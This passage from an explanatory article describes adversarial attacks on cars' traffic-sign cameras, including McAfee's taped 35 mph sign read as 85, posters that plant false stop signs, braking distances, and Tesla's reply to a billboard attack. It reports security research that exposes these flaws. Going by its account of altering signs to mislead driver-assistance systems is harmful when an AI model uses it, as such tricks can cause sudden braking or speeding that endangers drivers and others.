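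A misread sign can change a car's speed if the cruise control adopts the detected limit. McAfee, a security company, stuck about two inches of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. A 2016 Tesla with an older Mobileye camera read the sign as 85 and began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. The car accelerated only if the driver switched on the cruise control by tapping its lever twice. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera didn't misread the sign in limited tests. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions deal with such cases, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced plans to fix the older system. The tape altered a real sign, but the cruise control would presumably have responded the same way if the camera had read a logo as an 85 mph sign.

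Braking for a false stop sign is the most dangerous outcome, and the timing of detection matters. Wang estimates that Zhao's noise poster would usually put a false stop sign into a car's memory, but the car in Ma and colleagues' simulator never stopped for it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to late detection. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects a stop sign 15 metres away has to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly, and that is close to an emergency stop. If it detects the sign at 30 metres, 3.2 m/s² is enough.

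A false speed limit has no such deadline, because the cars in Wang's test applied a new limit only after passing the sign. Detecting it at close range was therefore as good as detecting it from far away. An altered logo that works only in the last ten metres would be ineffective as a false stop sign but could still be effective as a false speed limit.

When the Ben-Gurion group reported its billboard attack, Tesla replied that Autopilot is for fully attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over. The researchers answered that people don't use it that way. Paying attention helps a great deal when the car shows a wrong icon or accelerates slowly, but it helps less when the car brakes suddenly, because the driver can respond only after the car has begun to slow, and the driver behind has to respond too.
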